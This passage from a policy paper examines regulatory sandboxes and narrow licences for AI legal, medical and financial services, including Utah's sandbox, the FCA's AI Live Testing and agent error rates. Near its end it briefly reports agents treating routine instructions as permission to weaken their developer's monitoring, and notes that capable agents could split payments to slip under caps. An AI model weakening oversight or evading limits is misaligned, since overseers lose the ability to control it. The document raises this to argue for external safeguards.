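That is decent evidence against regulatory capture in deciding which firms to admit. It is much harder to tell how strictly the FCA judges the tests themselves, because the regulator keeps firms' proposals confidential and its published case studies rarely contain results. Utah has been more open. Doctronic's contract is public, and many people have read it and argued about the company's agreement rate.

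Critics also say that customers and investors may mistake admission to a sandbox for official approval. In *Apply to the Regulatory Sandbox*, the FCA tells firms not to apply if they mainly want an endorsement. But it wrote in 2017 that its oversight gave investors "a degree of reassurance", and it now advertises the finding that sandbox firms are 50% more likely to raise funding. Advertising that finding makes it harder to discourage firms from applying for the endorsement.

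The best defence is that the reassurance may be justified. If FCA staff have checked a firm's security and made it hold enough capital, an investor has good reason to think better of the firm. The danger is that people will assume the check covered more than it did. A customer who sees a firm on the official register will probably not ask whether anyone has measured how often its advice is wrong.

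Another objection is that sandboxes are too small to teach regulators much. By the end of 2023 the FCA had accepted 172 firms in seven and a half years, spread over fields including payments, insurance, mortgages and investments. Each firm had its own product and safeguards, so the FCA could rarely compare one test with another. Tests also last only about six months. That is long enough to find out whether a payment arrives, but a customer who receives bad pension advice at 35 may not discover it until retirement.

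Officials can still learn from a single firm where a rule does not fit. One start-up that cannot meet the capital requirement for insurers is enough to show that the requirement keeps small firms out. Estimating an error rate, however, takes a larger sample. The FCA seems to accept part of the criticism, since it plans to make more use of groups of firms that test similar products, starting with stablecoins (digital tokens designed to hold a steady value), which it says will produce comparable evidence.

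### AI Live Testing

The FCA has applied some of the same ideas to AI. In 2025, about 31% of applications to its sandbox and its advice service, Innovation Pathways, involved AI. One sandbox firm, Count Finance, tested an app that gives fully automated, personalised advice on savings and investments. According to the FCA, the test covered the algorithm's accuracy and reliability as well as the firm's internal controls. The FCA's published account does not include an error rate or the number of customers.

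In October 2025 the FCA also began a separate programme, AI Live Testing, for firms whose systems are close to release. Towers (2026), who runs the FCA's data science unit, presents it as a way to get past "POC paralysis", in which a company builds a proof of concept but never puts it into use. Firms get help from FCA staff and from Advai, a London company that tests AI systems.

The first group was Gain Credit, Homeprotect, NatWest, Monzo, Santander, Scottish Widows and Snorkl. Many of their projects concerned services for consumers. The FCA (2026) announced the second group in April: Aereve, Barclays, Coadjute, Experian, GoCardless, Scottish Widows again, UBS and Palindrome. They are testing AI that suggests investments to groups of similar customers, explains credit scores, checks customers' identities and looks for money laundering. At least one project involves agentic payments, in which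 an AI makes payments for a customer.

The programme is a poor guide to licensing because most of these companies already had licences. A bank does not need new permission to try an AI assistant, and can fall back on its existing staff if the assistant performs badly. In contrast, 87% of the firms that applied to the sandbox and Innovation Pathways in 2025 were start-ups with fewer than ten employees. Lessons from Barclays may not apply to a firm of that size whose only product is the AI.

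So far the FCA has published advice rather than results. Its *AI in financial services* (2026), issued in October 2026, collects good and poor practice, drawing on the tests, its supervision and its contacts with industry. LawFuel's *Law & AI* (2026) summarises the guidance's three subjects as the treatment of consumers, especially vulnerable ones; governance and accountability; and operational resilience, which means keeping services running when something breaks. *FCA guidance warns about 'overreliance' on AI providers* (O'Hanlon, 2026) reports that the FCA sees a risk of firms depending too heavily on their AI suppliers.

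That risk applies to small firms too. If several legal and medical services use the same supplier's model, one bad update could affect all of them in the same week, and each regulator would see only its own part of the problem.

The second group's tests should finish by the end of 2026, and the FCA's *AI Live Testing* (2025) promises an evaluation in the first quarter of 2027. The evaluation would be most useful if it included how many decisions each system made, how often a person overruled it and what happened to the customers. Without that information, regulators elsewhere would learn how the FCA ran the programme but not whether the systems were safe.

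### Which features suit AI firms

The deposit cap is the most useful feature to copy because it limits the total loss. Depositors at a British bank in mobilisation can lose no more than £50,000 between them. A task list sets no such limit. Doctronic's AI may renew only listed medicines, but the list does not limit how many patients can receive them, so one faulty update could affect everyone who renews that week. Garfield's limit of £10,000 applies to each claim, so 600 claims could put as much as £6 million at risk.

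A regulator could also cap total exposure under either licence. For Garfield, it could limit the combined value of open claims that no lawyer has checked. A cap of £500,000 would allow 50 claims of the maximum size or 500 claims of £1,000, and the firm could take on more by having a lawyer check some of them.

For prescriptions, the cap would have to count patients. Suppose a software update causes a dangerous error in 1% of renewals. If Utah capped the new version at 200 patients until physicians had checked a sample of its work, about two would receive a dangerous renewal, compared with about 50 if it had handled 5,000. Utah's early phases already limit numbers in roughly this way, but the final phase has no limit. A cap that returned after every major update would keep protecting patients after the final phase begins.

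A cap on patient numbers would still be weaker than the cap on deposits, because a compensation scheme can repay a saver in full but cannot reverse a fatal bleed. The cap would limit how many people a fault could hurt but not how badly, so high-risk medicines would still need their own checks.

Australia's limited launch is also worth copying. Xinja got its full licence before showing it could make money, and an AI service could do the same. At the physician costs assumed earlier, Doctronic would lose $2 on each renewal if the state restored full review, or $20,000 a month on 10,000 renewals. The state could require the company to keep enough in reserve to cover several months of those losses. Otherwise the company might have to stop serving patients when the state needed it to slow down and check its work.

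Exit plans need little adaptation for AI services. The FCA makes every sandbox firm prepare one, and Australia now wants new banks to consider early how they would return deposits. An AI clinic could arrange in advance for another practice to take over its patients and their records. Doctronic's contract does not require this.

It would be a mistake to copy mobilisation's order of work, in which a bank can finish its computer systems after it gets the licence. That works for a bank because almost nobody's money depends on the systems yet, but an AI clinic's software makes the medical decisions, so it has to work from the first patient.

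## What legal sandboxes and the first AI law firms showed

The FCA has published very little about what happened to the customers of its sandbox firms. The Utah Supreme Court, which regulates the practice of law in the state, has published more about its own sandbox. The court opened it in August 2020, four years before the state legislature created the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which is separate from it. The court's sandbox covers only legal services and admits firms with unusual owners or non-lawyer staff as well as firms that rely on software.

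The court wanted to help people who could not find or afford a lawyer. The Utah office that runs the sandbox for the court reported in its *Office of Legal Services Innovation Update* (2022) that 17 of the state's 29 counties are "legal deserts", with fewer than one lawyer per 1,000 residents. Firms can ask for waivers of two bans, one on non-lawyers owning law firms or sharing their fees, and the other on non-lawyers practising law. A company whose software gives legal advice needs the second waiver.

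### Stricter checks where lawyers do less

The court sorts firms into levels by how much a lawyer is involved. IAALS, a research institute at the University of Denver, describes the levels and their conditions as they stood in February 2025.

| Level | Who provides the service | Check before launch | Reports to the office | Audit of case files |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Lawyers, in a firm that non-lawyers partly own or share fees with | No test of the service | Every three months | None |
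| Moderate | Software or a non-lawyer, while a Utah lawyer oversees development and quality | No test of the service | Monthly | If the court asks for one |
| High | Software or a non-lawyer, with little or no continuing involvement by a lawyer | Two independent lawyers assess the service | Monthly | After 20–30 completed cases |

The court originally called these "levels of risk" but now calls them "levels of innovation", because "risk" sounded negative. The old name was more useful to clients, since a firm would be more likely to advertise that it is highly innovative than that it is high-risk.

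Firms report on every service they provide, including what the client asked for and received, the price, the legal outcome and any complaint. For an audit, the firm gathers 20 case files and removes the clients' names. The office then removes the firm's name and sends the files to two lawyers who know the relevant area of law. The lawyers review the files independently.

Using outside auditors who don't know whose files they are reading is a better design than relying on the firm's own staff, which is what Utah's AI office did for Doctronic's published agreement rates. The design would be stronger if the office picked the files at random.

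A firm can earn an annual licence, with lighter reporting, after at least 12 months and a compliance review. It must also have completed 50 services at the low level, 100 at the moderate level or 150 at the high level. But the licence lasts only as long as the sandbox, and no firm can exchange it for a permanent one. The court first set the sandbox's term at two years, then extended it to seven. The Utah State Bar's *Utah Legal Services Innovation Office* describes the project as in "Phase 2", with permission to continue until August 2027.

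### Software rarely worked alone

*An Interim Evaluation of Utah's Legal Regulatory Sandbox* (Cornett, Bednarz and Teufel, 2025), also published by IAALS, gives the fullest account of results. By January 2024, 105 firms had applied and the court had authorised 51, which together had provided 76,216 services.

About 79% of the services came from a lawyer, a lawyer's employee or document-completion software with a lawyer involved. Non-lawyers and other software provided the rest, also with a lawyer involved. The court authorised only one firm at the high level, and that firm withdrew without serving anyone. More than three years after it opened, the sandbox had therefore produced no evidence about legal software working with little or no help from a lawyer.

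It is hard to tell how much work software did even under a lawyer's oversight, because the official figures combine it with work by human non-lawyers. In an early update, IAALS counted more than 550 services delivered by software with a lawyer involved, out of a total of about 3,000 implied by the complaint rates in the same update.

Researchers at Stanford have compared Utah with Arizona, which began a different reform in the same year. Arizona repealed its ban on non-lawyer ownership and offered firms an ordinary licence, but unlike Utah it did not use this reform to let software or non-lawyers practise law. Engstrom, Knowlton and Ricca, in *Legal Innovation After Reform*, updated a 2022 study that had covered 39 participants in Utah and 19 in Arizona. In an interview about the new findings, Stanford Law School's *Regulatory Innovation at the Crossroads* (2025), they list the main kinds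 of firm:

- traditional law firms that have changed their ownership or business model
- companies such as LegalZoom that specialise in legal services or legal technology
- companies in other fields that have added legal services
- intermediaries that match clients with lawyers

Individual consumers were by far the main clients in both states. Only Utah had non-profits that focused on people with low incomes, and the researchers take this as evidence that letting non-lawyers practise law matters for the poorest clients.

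Even firms built around software tended to combine it with help from people. The 2022 edition of *Legal Innovation After Reform* describes Hello Divorce, a company that a Californian divorce lawyer set up with money from non-lawyers. Its cheapest packages consist of online forms and automated legal information, and the more expensive ones add help from professionals. In most states the company must refer anyone who wants a lawyer to a separate law firm, but Utah's sandbox allowed it to offer everything, including lawyers, for one flat fee.

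The Stanford researchers conclude that the Utah sandbox "has not attracted the kinds of technologies that perhaps regulators had hoped for". One explanation is that it was closed to new applications for a year and a half, just when language models were making an AI law firm feasible. Applications reached 105 in February 2023, about three months after ChatGPT's release, and then the office stopped accepting them. The court did not tell it to resume until September 2024.

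Some companies told the sandbox's leaders that they had stayed away because a service legal only in Utah would not be viable. Companies that wanted to work without lawyers faced the strictest checks and could not expect a permanent licence afterwards. The lack of software-only services in Utah is therefore weak evidence that clients don't want them or that software could not provide them.

### Nine harm-related complaints

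By January 2024 the office had received 14 consumer complaints. Nine concerned one of the three harms it regulates: getting a wrong or inappropriate legal result, failing to exercise one's rights because of ignorance or bad advice, and buying an unnecessary or inappropriate service. That is one harm-related complaint per 8,468 services. Cornett and colleagues also repeat the office's figure of one complaint of any kind per 4,011 services, but that would require 19 complaints, not 14.

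The rate of harm-related complaints has fallen over time. Above the Law's *Legal Reforms In Utah & Arizona Made Law Better* (2022) quotes Stanford's earlier figures, which show six harm-related complaints by the end of June 2022, or one for every 3,892 services. Five other complaints concerned matters such as a provider's tone. Over the next 19 months, the total number of services more than tripled, but there were only three more harm-related complaints, or about one for every 17,600 new services. The firms may have improved, but the work also changed. Wills and other end-of-life planning were the largest category for most of the early period, but business, military and immigration matters later overtook it.

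At the time of the 2022 study, Arizona reported no complaints against its new firms. Utah requires its firms to report complaints, so the lack of complaints in Arizona reflects how the two states collect them more than the quality of Arizona's lawyers.

The office also audited three firms, all at the moderate level. It found no "material or substantial harm to consumers" and rated the services at least satisfactory. These audits are better evidence than complaints because lawyers reviewed the work itself. But if each audit covered 20 files, finding no serious harm in the 60 files rules out, with 95% confidence, only harm rates above about 5%. Eisenberg, a Utah trial lawyer, counted three completed audits and one in progress in August 2022, so the office had added little to this evidence by the time of the evaluation.

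The evaluators had some stake in the project. The court built its sandbox largely on a model that IAALS had published, and Lucy Ricca of the Stanford team was the first executive director of the office that runs it. They therefore know the sandbox well, and have not hidden its problems. Cornett and colleagues, for example, call the data on quality "extremely limited".

### What complaints miss

A client can complain only after noticing that something went wrong. One of Utah's three harms is failing to exercise a right through ignorance, and people harmed this way are the least likely to complain because they do not know they had the right. A mistake in a will may stay hidden until the client has died. End-of-life planning was the sandbox's largest category in 15 of the first 18 months with data, so some of its worst mistakes could take decades to appear.

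The number of harmed clients therefore depends on how many of them complain:

**Harm rate = harm-related complaints ÷ (services × share of harmed clients who complain)**

For Utah's nine complaints and 76,216 services, and assuming that all nine were justified, this gives:

| Share of harmed clients who complain | Harmed clients | Harm rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 18 | 0.02% |
| 10% | 90 | 0.12% |
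| 1% | 900 | 1.2% |

Nobody knows which row is closest to the truth. The last one is plausible for legal work, since a harmed client would have to notice the mistake, blame the provider and report it to a regulator. The complaint count is still useful for detecting disasters, though it is a poor way to detect mediocre advice. If a software fault had ruined thousands of cases in obvious ways, such as by causing missed court dates, the office would surely have received more than nine complaints about harm.

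In March 2023 the court accepted criticism that waiting for complaints was too passive. It ordered firms to ask every client to rate from 0 to 10 how likely they were to recommend the service, and to say how it had helped them. This gives the court many more responses, but they mostly measure satisfaction. Someone with a badly drafted will may give the firm a 10 because the website was easy to use and the price was low.

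The court also set out to judge risk against the alternatives available to clients. This is sensible, because a mediocre automated service may be much better than no help. But Cornett and colleagues point out that nobody systematically tracks equivalent data on traditional legal services, so the court cannot tell whether one harm-related complaint per 8,468 services is better or worse than the rate at ordinary law firms.

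An AI law firm could produce better evidence fairly cheaply. A regulator could take 300 of its closed files at random, mix them with files from ordinary firms and ask lawyers to mark them all without knowing which firm each came from. If the lawyers found no serious mistakes in the AI firm's 300 files, its true rate of serious mistakes would probably be below 1%. The lawyers would also find mistakes that clients hadn't noticed and so hadn't complained about, apart from those caused by facts the client never mentioned.

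### From 39 participants to 11

By Stanford's count, the number of participants in Utah's sandbox fell from 39 in 2022 to 11 at the end of April 2025. Over the same period, Arizona went from 19 licensed firms to 136.

The court caused much of the fall. From March 2023, a firm had to show that its authorisation would help it reach people the legal market served badly. From September 2024, those people had to be in Utah. Firms already in the sandbox had to meet the new test or leave, although the court could make accommodations for some. The court also excluded for-profit immigration services, even though immigration had been the second-largest category in January 2024.

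The court gave practical reasons. It said some low-level firms had used "a disproportionate amount of Innovation Office resources" that would be better spent on firms with more to offer consumers. Of the 51 firms authorised by January 2024, 37 were low-level, meaning that lawyers did the legal work and only the ownership or fee arrangements were new. The court also found that having so many different firms made the data hard to analyse.

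Stanford's researchers add that Utah's regulators worried about firms crowding into personal injury and mass claims, as was happening in Arizona. Those fields are profitable and already have plenty of lawyers. People who helped run the sandbox told the evaluators that resistance from parts of the legal profession had also influenced its rules.

Money was also short. Grants paid for the early years, the committee that recommends firms to the court consists of volunteers, and the sandbox's leaders considered the office badly understaffed. In early 2025 the court replaced an annual fee of $250 plus 0.5% of sandbox revenue with a flat $5,000, an odd change for a programme meant to reach people who cannot afford lawyers. A firm earning $100,000 in the sandbox now pays $5,000 instead of $750, while any firm earning more than $950,000 pays less than before.

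None of these reasons involves a finding that clients had been harmed. Utah's court mostly ran short of staff and attention, and it had devoted much of both to firms that posed little risk. The state's AI office has its own backlog of proposals and could easily do the same, so it would do well to decide early which kinds of proposal deserve a full review.

The totals for Arizona and Utah are not a fair test of whether a permanent licence works better than a waiver, because Utah was pushing firms out while Arizona was letting them in. Firms probably find it easier to raise money when their permission has no end date. Arizona's growth has brought more ownership by private equity and litigation funders, and a concentration in personal injury work, which the court there does not restrict.

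Outsiders will find Utah's later years harder to study. In early 2025 the office replaced its archive of monthly reports with a summary table that had fewer figures. It has since resumed posting monthly numbers, but without the archive.

### Garfield's first year

England's approach is closer to Arizona's, because Garfield has an ordinary law firm licence. England publishes no equivalent of Utah's monthly reports, so its record consists mainly of what the firm has chosen to announce.

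Garfield says it recovered or resolved more than £500,000 for its users in just over a year, from more than 600 claims, according to the law firm Slaughter and May. That averages about £830 per claim started, although some must still be open. The average suggests that many users are chasing debts too small to interest a traditional firm, as Garfield's founders had hoped.

The total is weak evidence of the quality of the work. "Resolved" could mean that the customer paid in full, that the two sides settled for half the debt, or that the client dropped the claim. Some customers would have paid after a formal letter from anyone. The number of failed claims and the reasons they failed would be far more informative.

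Garfield's first reported court win came in June 2026, in Tamires Camal Taquidir's £7,000 claim at Wandsworth County Court (Computer Weekly, *Artificial intelligence-based law firm wins in court*, 22 June 2026). Philip Young believes it was the first victory for an AI-powered law firm in any court.

The contested trial was a decent test of Garfield's court papers, but few of its cases reach trial, and the firm itself publicised this one. Nobody outside the firm can say how many other cases it lost, if any. The judgment is also unreported, so other lawyers cannot see what the judge thought of the arguments.

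Garfield also needed a human for the hearing, because someone had to question the witnesses about who had promised what. Shortly before the trial it instructed the barrister Dominic Li, who described the advocacy as "a fundamentally human exercise", though as a barrister he has an interest in that view.

### LawFairy's first completed case

Even less has been published about LawFairy. Rose reported in *First satisfied client for groundbreaking technology-only law firm* (November 2026) that the firm had completed its first case for a consumer, a Swiss man it calls Tony.

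Tony discovered that his immigration adviser had prepared his visa application under the wrong category. LawFairy's software identified the right one and explained why. The same day, LawFairy put him in touch with Jasmine Ashley-Tagoe, a consultant solicitor at the law firm Setfords. She found further unresolved issues, corrected the application and took it through to approval in September.

The software got right something that a human adviser had got wrong, which shows why it would be unfair to compare automated services with perfect lawyers. But Tony still needed a solicitor. If he had simply filed under the category LawFairy recommended, his application might have failed because of the other problems.

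LawFairy seems to accept this. Clients can now go on to pay separately for advice from one of 12 law firms or a few consultant solicitors, and LawFairy does not plan to give that advice itself. Its founder, Raj Panasar, describes the business as "a new layer between the public and the legal profession". A single success, chosen by the firm, does not show how often its assessments are right. The firm could find out by asking its panel solicitors to record each time they disagree with an assessment.

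### Newer firms with more lawyers

The AI-driven firms that opened later in 2026 have given lawyers a bigger role. At Conclusive Legal, which launched in November with SRA approval, AI writes first drafts and a solicitor checks everything before it leaves the firm. The founder, Jessica Fitzgerald, told Legal Futures that this checking is becoming a key part of a solicitor's job, and that strategy is the most valuable thing her firm's lawyers still provide.

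She also said there was "no room" for invented material, because the AI may use only a database of trusted sources. That goes too far, since a model can still misdescribe a genuine case. She also mentioned a more persuasive test, in which someone planted 152 problems in a document and the AI found all but one. But one miss in 152 is consistent with a true miss rate of up to about 3.6%, and planted problems may be easier to find than real ones. The test also doesn't show how often the AI flags problems that aren't there.

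Conclusive's prices reflect its lawyers' time. It charges at least £795 for a formal letter before a court claim, including a 30-minute call, while Garfield charges a few pounds for its opening letters. The comparison is rough because Conclusive takes larger and more complicated disputes, but its letter alone would use up most of a £900 debt. Firms like Conclusive can make litigation cheaper for a business with a £20,000 dispute, but they are too expensive to replace Garfield for a decorator with a small unpaid invoice.

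Kyra Law, which advises start-ups, took its first clients in April 2026 and now has more than 150, with annualised revenue above £1 million. AI does much of the legal work and nearly all the administration, but a qualified solicitor approves everything the firm sends out. Co-founder Joey Irwin says other firms quoted one client £30,000 and eight weeks for a fundraising, while Kyra quoted £10,000 and could finish by the end of the month (Rose, 2026, *AI-native startup looking to "redesign how a law firm works"*).

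Kyra is not currently regulated as a law firm, presumably because routine company work mostly falls outside the reserved activities. The SRA can still discipline Kyra's solicitors, but Kyra has no licence that the SRA could use to limit what its AI does.

| Firm | SRA-authorised | Lawyers' part in the work | Published results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Garfield | Yes | Oversight of the system; a barrister for the reported trial | Over 600 claims started, over £500,000 recovered or resolved, one reported court win |
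| LawFairy | Yes | Outside solicitors advise clients who want more help | One completed consumer case |
| Conclusive Legal | Yes | A solicitor checks everything | One test with planted problems |
| Kyra Law | No | A solicitor approves everything | Over 150 clients, over £1 million in annualised revenue |

None of the four has published an error rate. The two newer firms plan to grow by adding lawyers. Kyra has three full-time solicitors and one part-time, with three more about to join, and Conclusive is looking for more consultants.

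### Whether any firm's scope has widened

Neither of the first two English firms appears to have widened its scope. Garfield was considering housing disrepair claims when it launched in 2025, but Slaughter and May's account of the court win, more than a year later, still describes a service for debts of up to £10,000. LawFairy covers more than 70 immigration and nationality routes, but it still assesses eligibility, as it set out to do.

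Garfield's licence is wide, so the SRA was probably not the obstacle. Garfield's founders may have decided that unpaid invoices provide enough work, or that housing claims need more judgement than the system can provide. LawFairy has said that it prefers to leave advice to others.

In Utah, a firm in the court's sandbox must apply before it adds a new area of law, and the court's main changes since 2023 have narrowed the sandbox. The AI office has shortened Doctronic's list of medicines, and it allowed AI to write first prescriptions through a new agreement with a different company, Nolla Health.

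So far, regulators have extended AI's permitted work by licensing new firms for new tasks. None of these firms has publicly moved to a harder kind of task on the basis of its results. That may only be because they are new, since Garfield, the oldest of the English firms, has been licensed for less than two years.

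## Whether scoped licences can cover general agents

Garfield's software chases debts and Doctronic's renews prescriptions, so a regulator can write down what each may do. A general agent plans and carries out many kinds of task with many tools, and nobody can list all its work in advance. According to The Law Society's *The future of agentic AI in legal practice*, such systems "set goals, plan actions and execute strategies" without needing human instruction. A person still has to request something, but may not know which steps the agent will take.

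Suppose a self-employed decorator tells a general agent to sort out her cash flow. The agent might search her email for unpaid invoices, send reminders, start a court claim against one customer, move some savings to cover this month's bills and apply for an overdraft. It would have done work that normally involves a law firm and a bank, all from one instruction.

### Approving kinds of action

If an agent can use any of ten tools at each of 20 steps, there are 10²⁰ possible sequences. A reviewer who checked one sequence every second would need about three trillion years to check them all.

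Regulators license people without checking every sequence of actions they might take. A solicitor can do a day's work in an astronomical number of orders, so the Solicitors Regulation Authority makes rules about particular acts, such as handling client money. A regulator could approve an agent's actions in the same way, by class or by consequence. Approving by class means approving kinds of action, such as reading a file, messaging a customer or paying a supplier. Approving by consequence means judging an action by how much harm it could do and whether anyone can undo it, whichever tool the agent uses.

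In *The Mills Review*, the FCA's review of AI in retail finance, Mills (2026) predicts that firms will work roughly like this, with more automation for routine, easily reversed tasks and stronger controls on actions that are high in value or matter a lot to the customer.

Approving by class works only if each tool does one kind of thing. A web browser counts as one tool, but an agent can use it to reach the decorator's bank, the court's claim form and an online pharmacy, so a licence that allowed "browsing" would allow nearly everything. The firm would have to replace the browser with narrower tools, such as one that can pay only existing suppliers. That would make the agent less useful, since much of its appeal is that it can use websites nobody prepared for it.

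Actions that are harmless alone can also cause harm together. If the agent may read the decorator's bank balance and email her customers, it could tell a customer that she is nearly broke to explain why she needs the money. A reviewer can catch many such problems by checking pairs of actions. Ten tools make only 100 ordered pairs, so a person could check them all in a day and forbid the dangerous ones, such as messaging an outsider after reading private accounts. This would be a good start, though it would miss harm that needs three or more steps.

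A limit on each payment, like Garfield's cap on each claim, does not limit the total. Limits on an agent therefore need to cover totals over a day or a month, and something other than the agent has to keep count. The decorator's bank is well suited to keeping that count.

### Small error rates over many steps

If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and its errors are independent, its chance of completing 50 steps without a mistake is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%.

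| Reliability per step | 10 steps | 50 steps | 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 61% | 13% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 95% | 82% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99.5% | 98% |

To complete 98% of its 50-step tasks without a mistake, an agent would need to get about 99.96% of steps right.

The calculation is too pessimistic in one respect, because agents can correct their own mistakes. If an agent corrects four in five, the rate of uncorrected errors falls from 1% to 0.2% per step, and it completes about 90% of its 50-step tasks correctly. Mistakes may also cluster. If an agent with the same 1% average error rate made all its mistakes in 2% of tasks, getting half the steps wrong in each, it would complete the other 98% correctly. People might notice the failures because so many steps would be wrong.

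Errors that depend on each other can also be harder to spot. If the agent misreads an invoice for £900 as £9,000, the reminder, the claim form and the cash-flow forecast will all show the wrong figure, so a reviewer who compares them will find no discrepancy.

Agents have become much better at long tasks. Mills cites research by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, that measures software tasks by how long they take a person. The length of task that leading models complete about half the time rose from about four minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026.

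However, a 50% success rate is far too low for a licence. If the agent were equally likely to fail in every minute of work, a model that succeeds half the time on 12-hour tasks would succeed at least 98% of the time only on tasks of up to about 21 minutes. Newer models will do better than February's, and filing a small claim differs from writing software. But a regulator should ask how long a task the agent can complete at the required reliability, which will be much shorter than the length it can complete half the time.

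Approval gates can stop a mistake before the agent builds on it. But checking all 50 steps at three minutes each would take the decorator two and a half hours, in which time she could have done much of the work herself. She would also stop reading carefully long before the end. Gates make more sense before the few steps that are hard to undo.

### What evidence for a wider scope would cost

Doctronic's formulary shows how quickly the amount of evidence needed grows with scope. The signed contract with the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy lists 192 medicines in nine classes. Physicians would have to review 48,000 renewals if the requirement were 250 for each medicine, but only 2,250 if it were 250 for each class.

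| | Reviews | Physician hours at three minutes each | Cost at $120 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 for each class | 2,250 | about 113 | $13,500 |
| 250 for each medicine | 48,000 | 2,400 | $288,000 |

A company handling 1,000 renewals a month would need four years to reach 48,000, even if requests fell evenly across the list. Doctronic's signed contract allows at most two years, including its one extension.

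Grouping saves nearly all this work by assuming that success with one medicine is evidence about the others in its class. This is reasonable for mistakes in steps that every renewal shares, such as reading a label or confirming an allergy, but not for mistakes about a particular drug. About 50 of the 192 medicines are in one class, for inflammation and pain, which includes ibuprofen, asthma inhalers, a mouthwash for gum disease and the steroid prednisone. It also includes hydroxychloroquine, a lupus drug that can damage the retina over several years, so long-term users need eye checks. An AI that never asked about eye checks could still do well with every other medicine in the class.

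If patients renewed all 50 medicines equally often, 250 reviews would include five for each medicine. Five renewals without a serious error are consistent with a serious error rate of up to 45%. In practice, reviewers would see many ibuprofen renewals and perhaps none for hydroxychloroquine.

A better rule would group medicines by what can go wrong with them. All drugs that require regular tests could form one group, whatever they treat. The state could also require a minimum number of reviews for each medicine. At 20 per medicine, the total would be 3,840 reviews. Finding no errors in 20 cases only rules out error rates above about 14%, but the reviewers would have looked at every drug on the list.

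The first difficulty with a general agent is deciding what to count. Dividing its regulated work into 500 kinds of task and doing 250 reviews of each would require 125,000 reviews. The tasks would also have less in common than the medicines do, because filing a debt claim correctly is very weak evidence that an agent can choose a pension well. The reviewers would need to include lawyers, doctors and financial advisers.

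Some evidence about an agent should carry over from one field to another. An agent that stays within a spending limit, stops when told to and asks when an instruction is unclear will probably behave similarly in other work. A company can test these behaviours cheaply with thousands of simulated tasks. A regulator could then accept the same evidence across fields that the agent respects limits, and ask for separate evidence of its competence in law or medicine.

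Good behaviour in tests doesn't guarantee good behaviour in use. In October 2026, OpenAI reported cases in which its agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's monitoring. Relying only on an agent to respect a limit would be unwise when a bank or pharmacy could enforce it.

### Twelve-month terms and faster models

Utah signed its 12-month agreement with Doctronic in October 2025. That month, Mazeika and colleagues introduced the Remote Labor Index, which tests AI agents on real freelance projects and measures how often their work is at least as good as a professional's. The best agent scored 2.5%. In November 2026, just after Doctronic's 12 months had ended, Anthropic reported that its model Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3%.

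A score of 41.3% means the agent still fell short of the professional on most projects, and freelance work is not regulated advice. But the change is too large for a regulator to assume that a limit written for last year's agents still makes sense. Mills counted more than 20 new frontier models between late 2025 and July 2026. If a company adopted even a few of them, its earlier evidence would repeatedly go out of date. If it kept its old model to preserve the evidence, its clients would get worse service than an unlicensed competitor could offer.

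Limits based on consequences last longer than limits based on what the AI can do reliably. A regulator would have to keep revising a list of tasks that agents perform well, but a £200 cap on unapproved payments protects the decorator equally whichever model she uses. This is a good reason to base licences for agents on possible losses. The cap needs to apply to total payments, because a more capable agent will also be better at splitting a large payment into small ones.

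### The same help without a licence

A decorator who is owed money can pay Garfield to pursue the debt, or she can ask a general assistant to write a letter demanding payment. In England the company behind the assistant needs no licence for this, because general legal advice is not a reserved activity. If the agent also filed the claim for her, the company might be conducting litigation, which is reserved. She could avoid that question by submitting the claim herself.

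The same problem arises in finance. EconoTimes' *UK Regulator Urges AI Providers to Clarify Financial Advice Limits* (2026) reports the FCA's position that general-purpose chatbots fall outside its remit, while tools built to give financial advice would probably fall within it. A start-up that builds a careful pensions adviser may therefore need authorisation to answer a question that a general chatbot can answer without it. In *Is the FCA ignoring an obvious breach of the regulatory perimeter?* (2026), the lawyer Gareth Fatchett disputes the FCA's view, writing that it "deserves serious scrutiny". His objection is reasonable when an assistant knows somebody's age, income and savings and recommends a particular fund.

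According to Mills, about 26% of people in the FCA's research trusted general tools such as ChatGPT for financial advice. EconoTimes reports that only 40% of 5,026 consumers surveyed knew they would have no formal route to redress if such a tool gave them investment advice.

Prescriptions are different because a pharmacist has to fill them. A general assistant can tell a patient to keep taking lisinopril, but the pharmacist will not supply it without a valid prescription. Licensing restrictions work best where the other party to a transaction refuses to deal with an unlicensed provider.

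Regulators could exempt general assistants, license them or ignore them for now.

An exemption would give developers legal certainty. It would also protect access to help. Only about 9% of British consumers use traditional financial advice, so for most people the main alternative to a chatbot is no advice at all. The objection is that licensed firms pay for insurance, supervision and complaints handling while exempt competitors do not, so companies would have a good reason to call their products general. The FCA has asked providers for clear disclaimers, which cost little but are unlikely to do much to protect someone who has already decided to trust the answer.

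Licensing AI assistants would treat similar services alike and give users somewhere to complain. But a general assistant answers questions about law, medicine and money in dozens of countries, and its provider could hardly get a licence for each combination of subject and country. Many providers would make their models refuse such questions, which would hurt people with no other source of help more than people who can afford a professional. Some users also run freely available models on their own computers, with no provider for a regulator to license.

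Regulators can defend ignoring assistants because consumer protection law already covers some of the harm, and a rule written for this year's chatbots might fit next year's agents badly. Professional Adviser's *FCA stands firm on not advocating for legislative change on AI* (2026) reports that Sara Woodroffe, the FCA's head of consumer investments, said the regulator would not push for new legislation. However, regulators collect few complaints about services they do not regulate, so if they wait for evidence of harm, they may wait a long time even if harm is common.

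Mills wanted the FCA to review general-purpose models first, finishing within three to six months of the July report. He also suggested asking the government for stronger powers later, which is hard to reconcile with Woodroffe's remarks. One existing power that looks useful is the Designated Activities Regime, which lets the Treasury bring a single activity under regulation without making every company that does it seek full authorisation. For instance, the Treasury could designate taking payment for recommending a financial product in a chatbot's answer. That would address a serious conflict of interest without regulating ordinary conversation.

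The FCA has since paid more attention to what agents do. In November 2026 it set out expectations for technology providers and social media platforms as well as financial firms. Business Quarter's *FCA sets expectations for agentic AI* (2026) reports that technology companies could come under regulation as their systems become able to arrange borrowing, make payments easier or take investment decisions for consumers. Regulating actions is more workable than regulating conversations, because an action leaves a record and usually involves a regulated bank or lender. But this approach does not cover an assistant that guides somebody through each step of making a bad investment themselves.

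### Rival designs

Some proposals would apply licensing to the model rather than the service. In May 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a US Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license the development of models above a certain capability level. Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed a licensing body for developers later that year.

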